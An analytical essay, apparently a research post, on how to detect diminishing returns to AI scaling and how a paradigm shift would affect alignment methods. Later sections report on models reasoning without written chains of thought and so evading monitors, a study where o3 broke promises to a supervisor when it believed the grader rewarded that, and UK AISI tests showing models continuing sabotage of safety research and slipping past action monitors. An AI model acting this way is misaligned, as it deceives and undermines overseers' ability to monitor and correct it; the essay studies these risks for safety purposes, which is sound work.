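A model's benchmark score can level off while its ability keeps rising at the same rate, because no score can exceed 100%. If ability x starts at zero and rises by one unit a year, and the score is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the yearly scores are 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so the annual gains shrink from 23 points to 15, 7 and 3. Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling further. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), which predicts accuracy directly from the training budget, includes a version of its formula with a ceiling below 100%.

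Several tests are now of little use for detecting diminishing returns because scores are already close to the maximum. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar environments. Even a much better successor could add at most two points to the first score and a tenth of a point to the second.

The Epoch Capabilities Index accounts for benchmark saturation by fitting a separate S-curve to each benchmark, so harder tests can measure progress once models approach the maximum score on easier ones. The best score on the index has not plateaued. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

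Small changes in the index mean little, however. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives it 166. That two-point difference equals about seven weeks of progress at the current rate. The benchmarks behind the index also need checking. When Epoch AI reviewed a batch of benchmarks that October, it graded three as flawed and one as sound, and lacked the information to judge four more.

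### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker argued in a 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, that the relationship between compute and performance has become highly uncertain. Her main evidence is that small models now regularly beat much larger, older ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Dubach adds in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same pattern across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that results on practical tasks are "murky or inconsistent".

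Hooker is right that parameter count is a poor guide to performance, but it is also a poor measure of scale. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, the smaller model used about a fifth of the larger one's compute, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The rest of its performance advantage must come from better data and methods, which make a given amount of compute more productive and would do the same for a large model.

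Small models also improve partly by learning from large ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs. DeepSeek, for example, trained several small models on R1's answers. Developers also use large models to filter and write training text. If the largest models stopped improving, small ones would eventually lose this source of gains. Nobody has established how much of the small models' progress comes from large models, so the reply weakens Hooker's argument but doesn't refute it.

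Zhang and colleagues tested the claim with their own data. Between the earliest and latest models, the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. On both tests, the estimated benefit of extra parameters was larger for the latest models than for the earliest. Small models have caught up on tasks where practice on problems helps most, but larger models still have a clear lead on tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

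Even a general convergence among developers would be ambiguous. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with little compute will approach the performance of the richest ones, because additional compute brings smaller and smaller improvements. The ordinary scaling law also predicts a shrinking lead. With an exponent of 0.17, a developer with ten times a rival's compute has a loss 0.32 lower when the rival's reducible error is 1.00, but only 0.15 lower when it is 0.46. A shrinking lead is a sign of falling returns only if it shrinks faster than the scaling law predicts.

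### Returns to RL, and the cost of a finished task

For RL, the comparable measure is the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase in training compute. Ord read OpenAI's charts as showing a gain of about 16 percentage points on the AIME. A much smaller gain would be a warning sign on a test where scores are still well below the maximum. The AIME no longer works for this because o3 reached 88%, so a further tenfold increase could add at most 12 points. Returns can also appear to fall when a developer runs short of problems of the right difficulty. Ord's data end with o3 in 2025, so they are out of date.

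Another indicator is the cost of a completed task, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. A $1 attempt that works half the time costs $2 per success. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the price of a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats Epoch AI's most striking example. OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on a science test in January 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. That roughly 725-fold drop is far from typical, since Roodman's average rate would have given about 45-fold.

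The price of an old level of performance could keep falling long after the best models had stopped improving, so the cost of the newest abilities matters more for measuring returns to scaling. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of tasks at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Dividing time by success rate gives about 55 and 114 minutes per completed task, so the newer model was about twice as fast. These times come from simulations, and a faster model can still cost more.

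If this measure got worse over several generations, each improvement would be costing users more than the one before. But a chip shortage could also make the measure worse. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a rise of about 30% in the price of a GPU-hour early in the year. If the cost of a task also rises by 30%, the model needs no more compute than before.

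### Work that a program cannot check

The returns to RL might run out first on work that a program cannot score. In that case, results on automatically scored tasks would keep rising while the grades people give to other work level off.

The October 2026 round of Epoch AI's tests on real work had 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and staff graded the results as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks. With so few tasks and only one later round, in November, no trend is visible yet.

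The Remote Labor Index covers a longer period. It uses real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work. Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index launched in October 2025. By mid-2026 the best result was still below 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model meets every requirement on 3% of tasks in AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks.

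All-or-nothing grading can produce such numbers, which look like a plateau, even when agents are improving steadily. Suppose a project has 20 independent requirements and the client rejects it if any one is missing. A pass rate of 2.5% means an agent meets each requirement about 83% of the time, and a pass rate of 5% means about 86%. If the agent then halved its failure rate on each requirement, it would pass about 23% of projects. Partial marks, like those in Epoch AI's tests, would show the improvement much earlier.

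### Slower inputs and lower returns

Progress in a year depends on how much developers increase their inputs and on how much each increase is worth. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 of a tenfold increase. If the capabilities index rises by 14 points in the same time, each tenfold increase goes with about 20 points. The index could slow down to 8 points a year in two quite different ways:

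| Case | Tenfold increases a year | Index points per tenfold increase | Index points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 0.7 | 20 | 14 |
| Compute grows only 2.5-fold a year | 0.4 | 20 | 8 |
| Each increase is worth less | 0.7 | 11.4 | 8 |

The last two cases look the same on a graph of scores against time, but only the last one bends on a graph of scores against compute. Buying more chips would restore the old rate of progress in the second case, while the last would require a better method. The 20 points include gains from better algorithms and RL, so they overstate the gain from compute alone.

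Most of the current figures for the inputs come from Epoch AI. Its figure for usable text is taken from Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI* (2026).

| Input | Latest public estimate | What could cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | Growing 5-fold a year since 2020 | Companies disclose little about recent models |
| Cost of training | Growing 3.5-fold a year | Swings in chip prices |
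| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023 | A lull between generations of chips |
| Largest data centre | Equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips | Gaps between large openings |
| OpenAI's power capacity | 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024, 1.9 in 2025 | Newer chips do more with the same power |
| Usable text | About 300 trillion tokens, used up between 2026 and 2032 | Synthetic text and repeated use of the same text |

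Chip sales data could easily lead someone to announce a slowdown too soon. Epoch AI finds some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation of chips. Even a real slowdown in sales would take time to affect the leading companies, because they use only part of the world's supply. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the AI compute in operation. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

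After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's. To keep up fourfold growth, investment in AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's Josh You thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. He still sees no reason to expect AI progress to stop suddenly, because the stock of chips would keep growing and companies could still find better methods.

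Growth in training compute could slow before then. Sevilla and Edelman, both of Epoch AI, pointed out in a 2025 podcast that part of the fivefold growth came from longer training runs. Companies don't want to wait much longer than a few months for a model, since better chips and methods soon make a run out of date. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 2.5- to 3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop this growth. But according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they will increasingly have to borrow or raise money elsewhere.

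The supply of text also gives a rough date for when developers would run out of new material. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 27 times the outside estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that scale about two years after that model, in 2028. For larger runs, they would have to find other material or reuse the text.

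### What companies do with their compute

A company sees its own results long before anyone else, so outsiders can sometimes infer them from its choices. If developers keep moving compute from pretraining to RL or inference, they probably expect a better return there. This inference can be wrong, as it was when the pause in pretraining after GPT-4 proved temporary. A lasting shift away from pretraining, after RL has come to require a lot of compute, would be stronger evidence that returns to pretraining are diminishing.

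Public information about how labs split compute between pretraining and RL is poor. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but Sevilla and Edelman thought that the RL had taken less compute than the original training of Grok 3. OpenAI mentions major investments in both pretraining and RL for GPT-6 Astra but doesn't give the proportions.

Another indicator is a rival method whose error falls faster than a transformer's with each tenfold increase in compute. Transformers may then soon offer a poor return by comparison, even if their own scaling law holds. Neural translation had this kind of steeper slope while it was still worse on small training sets. A false alarm is likely if researchers tune the new method carefully and the transformer badly, or if the slope flattens at larger scale. None of the proposed successors to language models has yet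 shown a steeper slope on the same tasks.

### How long detection takes

Even a large slowdown can remain invisible for a long time. Suppose an ability such as the time horizon has been doubling every four months, and the doubling time suddenly lengthens to seven. After t months, the old trend predicts t/4 doublings and the model has achieved t/7, so the gap is

t/4 − t/7 = 3t/28 doublings

If a single estimate has a standard error of one doubling, a forecaster who waits for a gap of two standard errors will wait about 19 months, because the gap after t months is 3t/28 doublings. By then the model's horizon is about a quarter of what the old trend predicted. The assumed error is realistic, since METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings, which implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings.

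More measurements help in two ways. Averaging four independent estimates made at the same time halves the standard error and so halves the wait, to about nine months. A forecaster can also fit a line to estimates made at different times after the slowdown began. If the starting point and the old rate are known exactly, the standard error of the fitted slope is the error of one estimate divided by the square root of the sum of the squared times. The slope has changed by 3/28, or 0.107 doublings a month, so the forecaster needs

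sum of t² ≥ (2 × error / 0.107)²

With an error of one doubling, the right-hand side is about 348. If estimates are monthly, the sum first exceeds this in the tenth month, when 1² + 2² + … + 10² = 385.

| Estimates | Wait if the error is one doubling | Wait if the error is half a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the end | 19 months | 9 months |
| One every three months | 15 months | 9 months |
| One every month | 10 months | 6 months |

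These waits are optimistic. At the times in the table, chance errors would still keep the measured gap below two standard errors in about half of cases. With a single estimate, an 80% chance of detection takes about 27 months. Nobody knows the old trend exactly, and the errors for different models are not fully independent because the models take the same tests. Checking every month also raises the chance of a false alarm. Epoch AI changed its index to a Bayesian model in November 2026 partly to estimate uncertainty better, which would help forecasters judge how large a gap has to be to indicate a slowdown.

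The same arithmetic applies to apparent accelerations. Soon after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one data point barely changes the best estimate of a trend, and suggested waiting for the next one or two large releases.

### How AI-assisted research can hide a plateau

Progress can continue at the same rate while the returns to compute fall, if something else speeds up. Suppose compute supplies seven of the 14 index points a year and better algorithms supply the other seven. If the returns to compute then halve while AI assistance makes algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, compute supplies 3.5 points and algorithms 10.5. The total is still 14, so the decline would not appear in the trend until the assistance stopped growing or researchers ran out of good ideas.

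AI assistance is growing fast enough for this to matter. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month, though this measures use rather than benefit. In the spring, Todd thought AI had made Anthropic's researchers perhaps 1.6 times as productive, but overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. METR's later assessment implies a much larger effect.

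Separating the two causes requires an experiment. A developer could fix the algorithms and data at one date, train models of several sizes, and fit the scaling law. If the larger models fall short of the fitted trend, returns to scale have fallen, even if the company's newest models are improving quickly. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of successive periods is a rough public version of this experiment, since models from the same few months share many methods.

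### Which indicators would warn first

The ranking below is a judgement about timing, and the earliest signs are not the most conclusive.

| Rank | Indicator | When it could warn | Who could see it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supply of chips, power and text | About two years before compute growth slows | Anyone |
| 2 | A rival method with a steeper slope | Possibly years ahead, if someone runs the comparison | Researchers with modest compute |
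| 3 | Training error against the scaling law | During the training run | The developer |
| 4 | Gain per tenfold increase in RL compute | During training | The developer |
| 5 | Division of compute between stages | Months after the developer changes its plans | Staff, then journalists |
| 6 | Benchmark scores against compute | At release, if the compute is known | Anyone |
| 7 | Cost per completed task | After several releases | Customers |
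| 8 | Work that a program cannot check | After several releases and slow human grading | Professional testers |

Inputs are the earliest indicator. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so outsiders can often see how much compute will be available before anyone uses it. But a compute shortage would warn of slower progress, not of lower returns. Training loss is the earliest indicator that bears directly on returns and doesn't depend on a rival, but only the developer sees it. The press reported disappointment with Orion more than three months before outsiders could test it as GPT-4.5, but the reports did not include the loss. If companies published the predicted and actual loss of each large model, along with its compute, outsiders could tell as soon as the model came out whether a small improvement was due to a weak scaling law or a modest increase in scale. Companies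 have a strong reason to keep these figures secret, because competitors could use them to learn how well a company's methods work.

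## How a paradigm shift would change alignment priorities

A successor to language models would change which alignment research is worth doing, because most methods for aligning and overseeing AI rely on particular features of today's models. In training on human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Monitors, usually other AI systems, read a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. Interpretability researchers look inside the network for signs of what it is computing. Developers also test each model before release. Some laws impose extra duties when training uses more than a set amount of compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶.

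The ratings in the table are judgements.

| Method | What it relies on | If scaling continues | If the paradigm evolves | If another replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | People can tell good outputs from bad ones | Weakens | Weakens | Partly survives |
| Reading written reasoning | The model has to write out hard reasoning in words people understand | Weakens | Fails if reasoning is no longer in words | Fails |
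| Interpretability of transformers | Researchers know the network's design and can find meaning in its signals | Survives | Weakens | Simple tools survive, detailed findings don't |
| Testing before release | The model stays the same and behaves as it did in the tests | Weakens | Fails if the model keeps learning | Weakens, or fails if the successor keeps learning |
| Legal thresholds in training compute | Dangerous abilities take a lot of training compute | Survive | Weaken | Fail if the successor needs little compute |

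### If scaling continues

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes written reasoning as currently the most informative signal for a monitor. The report, written for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than 20 ways today's oversight could degrade.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. A transformer passes signals from its first layer to its last, and a late layer can send information back to an early one only through the text the model writes. A network with 100 layers can do roughly 100 sequential steps per token, so a calculation that needs 1,000 steps has to pass through the text. The text is usually readable because pretraining on human writing gives the words their ordinary meanings.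 During RL, developers mostly score only the final answer, so training doesn't directly push a model to make its reasoning look innocent. Models also write out some reasoning that they could have done silently, but monitors can't rely on this.

Korbak and colleagues called written reasoning a fragile opportunity, mainly because training methods and architecture might change. Better pretraining alone now seems able to weaken it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability at OpenAI: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better after pretraining were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. RL and training on text from other models could increase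 a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

UK AISI has found a large increase in how well models solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the models tested before it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes on a wider set of tasks. The same researchers had forecast from data up to April 2026 that this figure would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade, so the change probably came more than three years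 early.

A model that can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without writing out its reasoning can't necessarily plan a long, harmful project that way, because the project could take far more steps and the model would have to keep track of events as they happened. But models need to write out their reasoning for fewer and fewer tasks. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind UK AISI's December findings, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

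Outsiders don't know how much of this comes from scale. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional. OpenAI also disputes a press report that a new technique had made the reasoning less transparent. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) describes a public argument between Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had both signed the 2025 paper. Greenblatt called the change "extremely concerning", and Pachocki warned that confused reporting could start "a race into unmonitorability". The Stack quotes Korbak, who was at OpenAI when it released Astra, as writing that monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now".

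Human feedback also weakens as models improve, because people can't reliably rate work they don't understand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for this problem. Under the plan, called amplified oversight, AI systems help people judge the output of other AI systems, for example by pointing out errors that a person can then check. Tests also become less informative, because models increasingly recognise them and may then behave differently.

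Compute thresholds would work best in this future. The estimated training compute of Claude Mythos Preview is about 100 times the EU threshold, and later models built the same way would be further above it.

### If the paradigm evolves

More RL could change what models aim for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards instead of on what developers or users want. The two usually lead to the same behaviour in training, because the grader mostly rewards what developers want. The researchers separated them in three steps:

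1. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training.
2. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse.
3. They gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

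The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The effect of the model's belief about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during RL.

This is strong evidence that the late version was sensitive to its grader, but it comes from a single training run, and the trend was weaker on some other tests. Safety training might reduce the effect in released models, or it might only teach a model what graders reward in the situations the training covers. A reward-seeking model scores as well as an aligned one wherever the grader is right, so more human feedback of the same kind wouldn't correct the reward-seeking. The two models would differ where the grader is wrong or absent, and developers can't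 easily test those situations.

Developers may also adopt architectures that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, experts disagree about whether such designs will replace current ones. If they do, monitors will lose the text they now read. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) can rely on written reasoning only if leading AI systems remain similar to language models with readable reasoning. Developers could train another model to translate hidden reasoning into text, but nobody could fully check the translation because the original would not be in words.

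Within today's architecture, the decline may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that extra training largely restored the readability of models that had lost it, for instance through training that compressed their reasoning. The extra training also helped monitors predict the behaviour of ordinary models on three benchmarks. This suggests that developers should train for readable reasoning, as they already train for helpfulness. However, Korbak and colleagues warned that any direct training of the reasoning text may teach a model to write what the monitor is looking for instead of what the model is computing. The method is meant to avoid this, but no published test has tried it on a model as capable of silent reasoning as Astra.

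Korbak and colleagues also want developers to consider readability before they adopt a new architecture, and to return to an earlier version of a model if readability drops during training. The EU already has a reporting process that could include such information. According to TNW, companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, must send the AI Office a report on each model's evaluations and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market.

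Continual learning would undermine testing before release. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a coding assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, its weights differ from those the developer tested. If 1,000 customers each have a copy that learns separately, testing every copy monthly would take 12,000 tests a year instead of one. Developers would need cheap automatic tests, limits on how far a copy can change between tests, and a way to restore a copy to an earlier state.

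*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says that training on a narrow task can change a model's wider behaviour in unexpected ways, and that jobs lasting several weeks may encourage models to pursue goals over longer periods. It suggests repeating character training while the model is in use, to reinforce the personality and values the developer intends. Interpretability researchers might also find that what they learned about a network last month is no longer true.

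Compute thresholds would still cover the largest models in this future, but they would be a less reliable guide to ability. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but was the better model. If a model improves through longer reasoning or learning on the job, much of the relevant compute is used after release.

### If another paradigm replaces language models

In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander treats AI methods as an evolutionary tree and asks how recent the common ancestor of language models and a future AGI would be. The answer would also help predict which alignment methods would survive. Almost all of them would survive if the successor still used a transformer to write text. If the closest common ancestor were deep learning in general, researchers would keep the methods that need only a trainable network and access to its signals.

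Human feedback has already carried over from one AI paradigm to another. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to compare short clips of agents' behaviour, and used the comparisons to train agents that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. OpenAI later trained chatbots in essentially the same way. But human feedback has less to teach a language model, which has already learned from pretraining how people talk about good and bad behaviour. An RL agent without that background would have to learn its goals entirely from the reward.

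Linear probes, a simple interpretability tool, would also carry over. A probe multiplies each of a network's internal signals by a learned weight and adds the results, for example to estimate whether a statement is deceptive. Researchers could apply one to the lists of numbers in a JEPA if they had labelled examples from the new system. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues report that developers have begun to use probes in some products, while more advanced techniques are still experimental. Detailed findings about how a transformer's attention works would be of little use for a network without attention.

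Researchers would have no written reasoning to read if AI shifted to a brain-like agent or a planner that doesn't think in language. They could still inspect the outcomes a planner predicts for each plan, but they would have to decode those predictions first.

The most durable methods work from outside the system. A company can restrict an AI agent's access to files, money and networks, and check each action before it takes effect, without knowing what kind of network chose it. Shah and colleagues make this their second line of defence and treat the AI as an untrusted insider. The effectiveness of these controls depends on the system's capability rather than its paradigm. In UK AISI's December tests, recent models got past action-only monitors more often than earlier models did.

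Compute thresholds could entirely miss a successor to language models. Meta's JEPAs began to handle objects in simulation at about 10²² operations, a thousandth of the EU threshold. A robot that moves blocks is no cause for alarm, but a regulator would learn little about a different kind of system from a threshold chosen for language models. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to reach human-level ability with a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. With Chinchilla as the baseline, that is about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 1/17,000 of the EU threshold.

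### The case for studying current models

In 2016 Christiano argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on "prosaic" AI, meaning AI built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Researchers could start immediately, because they already had learning algorithms to work with. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that such methods would be enough to build powerful AI, and that whatever came instead would probably pose many of the same problems. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as valuable if powerful AI arrived within 15 years, when it was also most likely to come from known methods.

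Ten years later, this looks like good advice. Christiano wrote before the transformer existed, yet human feedback became a standard part of training. His claim that most unknown details would matter little has held up less well. Reading a model's reasoning became the most informative kind of monitoring because of two such details, the transformer's limited depth and its pretraining on human text. Researchers in 2016 could hardly have planned for this, and today's researchers may be just as unable to foresee what a successor to the transformer will make easy.

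Others, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that anyone could align prosaic AI without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that nobody had a rigorous argument that this was impossible. He added that if it were impossible, the world would need to know, because countries and companies would then have to agree not to build such systems.

Google DeepMind's plan is explicitly based on a similar assumption, that the current paradigm will remain the main route to more capable AI for the foreseeable future. Shah and colleagues give evidence that this will hold up to 2030. They argue that compute, data and algorithms can keep improving, that the current approach has a head start in money and expertise, that its success reduces the incentive to fund alternatives, and that no mature rival shows similar promise. They also assume that gradual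 increases in compute and research will not produce large, sudden jumps in ability.

DeepMind acknowledges that its plans depend on AI progress continuing within the current paradigm. If progress stalls, the plans become less relevant, but the danger is also smaller. If another paradigm takes over, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate, and DeepMind would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach.

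The head start is the least convincing part of the argument. Phrase-based translation had a head start too, and Google replaced it about two years after the first strong neural results. AMI Labs raised over a billion dollars for an alternative while language models were still improving quickly. But Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm very broadly, as learning and search that make use of growing compute and data. Under that definition, even a planner with a world model might count as a continuation. The broad definition makes the assumption more likely to hold, but it doesn't make the methods more transferable, because a system could satisfy it and still have no written reasoning to monitor.

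### A successor that arrives suddenly

Byrnes thinks more than 95% of people in AI safety are preparing for the wrong kind of system. If a brain-like algorithm can be trained on something like a single gaming GPU, a small group could go from unimpressive results to superintelligence before companies or governments reacted. Regulators couldn't find the project by looking for data centres, and developers would have little time to test it.

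Byrnes also expects a brain-like agent to be harder to align than a language model. A language model starts by imitating people, so it picks up ordinary human behaviour. A brain-like agent would choose whatever actions it predicted would lead to reward. People have innate drives that make them care about one another, but nobody knows how to write a reward function with the same effect. Byrnes expects that, without a technical breakthrough, such an agent would not care whether people live or die. He therefore wants researchers to work out suitable reward functions long before the learning algorithm exists.

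Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that someone could have made years earlier. The history of AI gives further reason to doubt such a leap, because deep networks, neural translation and the transformer all took years to reach their full strength. A brain-like algorithm would probably also learn poorly at first, which would give some warning. His compute estimate rests mostly on his own view of what the brain computes.

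These objections make a leap within weeks unlikely. They do less to weaken the claim about alignment, which would still hold if the successor took five years to develop. Højmark and colleagues' results also give that claim some support, since more RL made even a model pretrained on human text more inclined to follow the grader.

### Planners with built-in limits

LeCun expects a new paradigm to make AI safer. He argues that language models are hard to control because they produce text one token at a time, without any explicit objective that constrains the result, and users can often talk them out of their training. His "objective-driven" design would search for the plan with the lowest cost that also respects guardrails its designers have built in:

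minimise T(ẑ) subject to G(ẑ) ≤ g

Here ẑ is the outcome that the world model predicts for a plan, T measures how far that outcome falls short of the task, G measures harm, and g is the most harm the designers allow. Since the system checks every plan against G before acting, no prompt could make it choose a plan that fails the check.

G can fail because it applies to predicted outcomes, not real ones. Suppose the search considers 10,000 harmful plans and the world model wrongly predicts that one in 1,000 of them is harmless. Ten harmful plans then pass the check. If one of them also appears to complete the task best, the planner will choose it, and a more thorough search will find more such plans. The designers also have to define harm in terms of the numbers that the encoder produces. The encoder in Zhang and colleagues' JEPA at first missed the robot, and a guardrail built on such an encoder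 would not detect the robot hitting someone.

LeCun's design would still have the advantage that engineers could examine the objective and the rejected plans separately, and test each part. Whether that is enough depends on how accurate world models become in unfamiliar situations, and current models are far too limited to show how accurate later ones will be.

### Leaving the problem to AI

If AI systems will soon do most research, they might also work out how to align whatever comes next. Shah and colleagues use the term bootstrapping for a process in which people align one generation of AI, which then aligns its successor better than people could. Bootstrapping is an attractive answer to a paradigm shift because the system that discovers a new approach could study its safety at the same time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists some reasons for optimism. Automation could give people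 more time for oversight. AI agents also leave far more complete records of their work than human researchers do, and companies can monitor them continuously.

Some of those records are chains of thought, which are becoming less informative. Shah and colleagues also point out that bootstrapping requires an aligned AI. Restricting an AI's access and checking its actions can prevent a disaster, but they can't make it try its best at alignment research, and people may be unable to tell whether the research is sound.

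UK AISI tested whether Claude models would undermine safety research. It reported that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused to help with this research much less often than earlier models. But Mythos Preview continued existing sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not show this problem. UK AISI tested only a limited number of scenarios and couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the tests.

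Patel's case for fast automated AI research depends on good metrics, and alignment has none as good as the loss on unseen text. AI may therefore become good at finding a successor before it becomes good at aligning one. Developers could counter this by giving alignment research a larger share of their AI agents' time, but this would slow their other work.

### Dividing the effort

Suppose the chance that dangerous AI comes from the current paradigm is p, and researchers spend a share x of their effort on that case and the rest on a successor. If f(e) is the benefit of an effort e, the expected benefit is

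p f(x) + (1 − p) f(1 − x)

The best split is the one at which a little more effort would help equally in both cases. It depends on how quickly returns diminish:

- With logarithmic returns, every doubling of effort adds the same benefit. The condition is p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), so x = p.
- With square-root returns, four times the effort doubles the benefit. The condition is p/√x = (1 − p)/√(1 − x), so x = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²).

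If p is 0.7, the current paradigm should get 70% of the effort with logarithmic returns and 84% with square-root returns. Square-root returns diminish more slowly, which favors concentrating more effort on the more likely possibility.

This assumes that work on one paradigm is useless for the other. Suppose a share t of the work on current models also helps with a successor. The successor then benefits from (1 − x) + tx of the effort, and with logarithmic returns the best split becomes x = p/(1 − t), up to a maximum of 100%. The current paradigm should get 88% of the effort if 20% of the work carries over, and all of it if 30% does.

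Lead time has a similar effect. Suppose the budget covers five years of work, and the whole field could switch to the successor once people recognised it. One year of warning would then add effort equal to 20% of the budget. If the warning adds a fraction F of the budget, both formulas give the original share multiplied by 1 + F.

| Assumption, with p = 0.7 | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
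|---|---|---|
| No transfer and no warning | 70% | 84% |
| 10% of work on current models helps with the successor | 78% | 95% |
| 20% of work on current models helps with the successor | 88% | 100% |
| 20% of work on the successor helps with current models | 63% | 77% |
| One year of warning | 84% | 100% |

*Share of effort that should go to the current paradigm*

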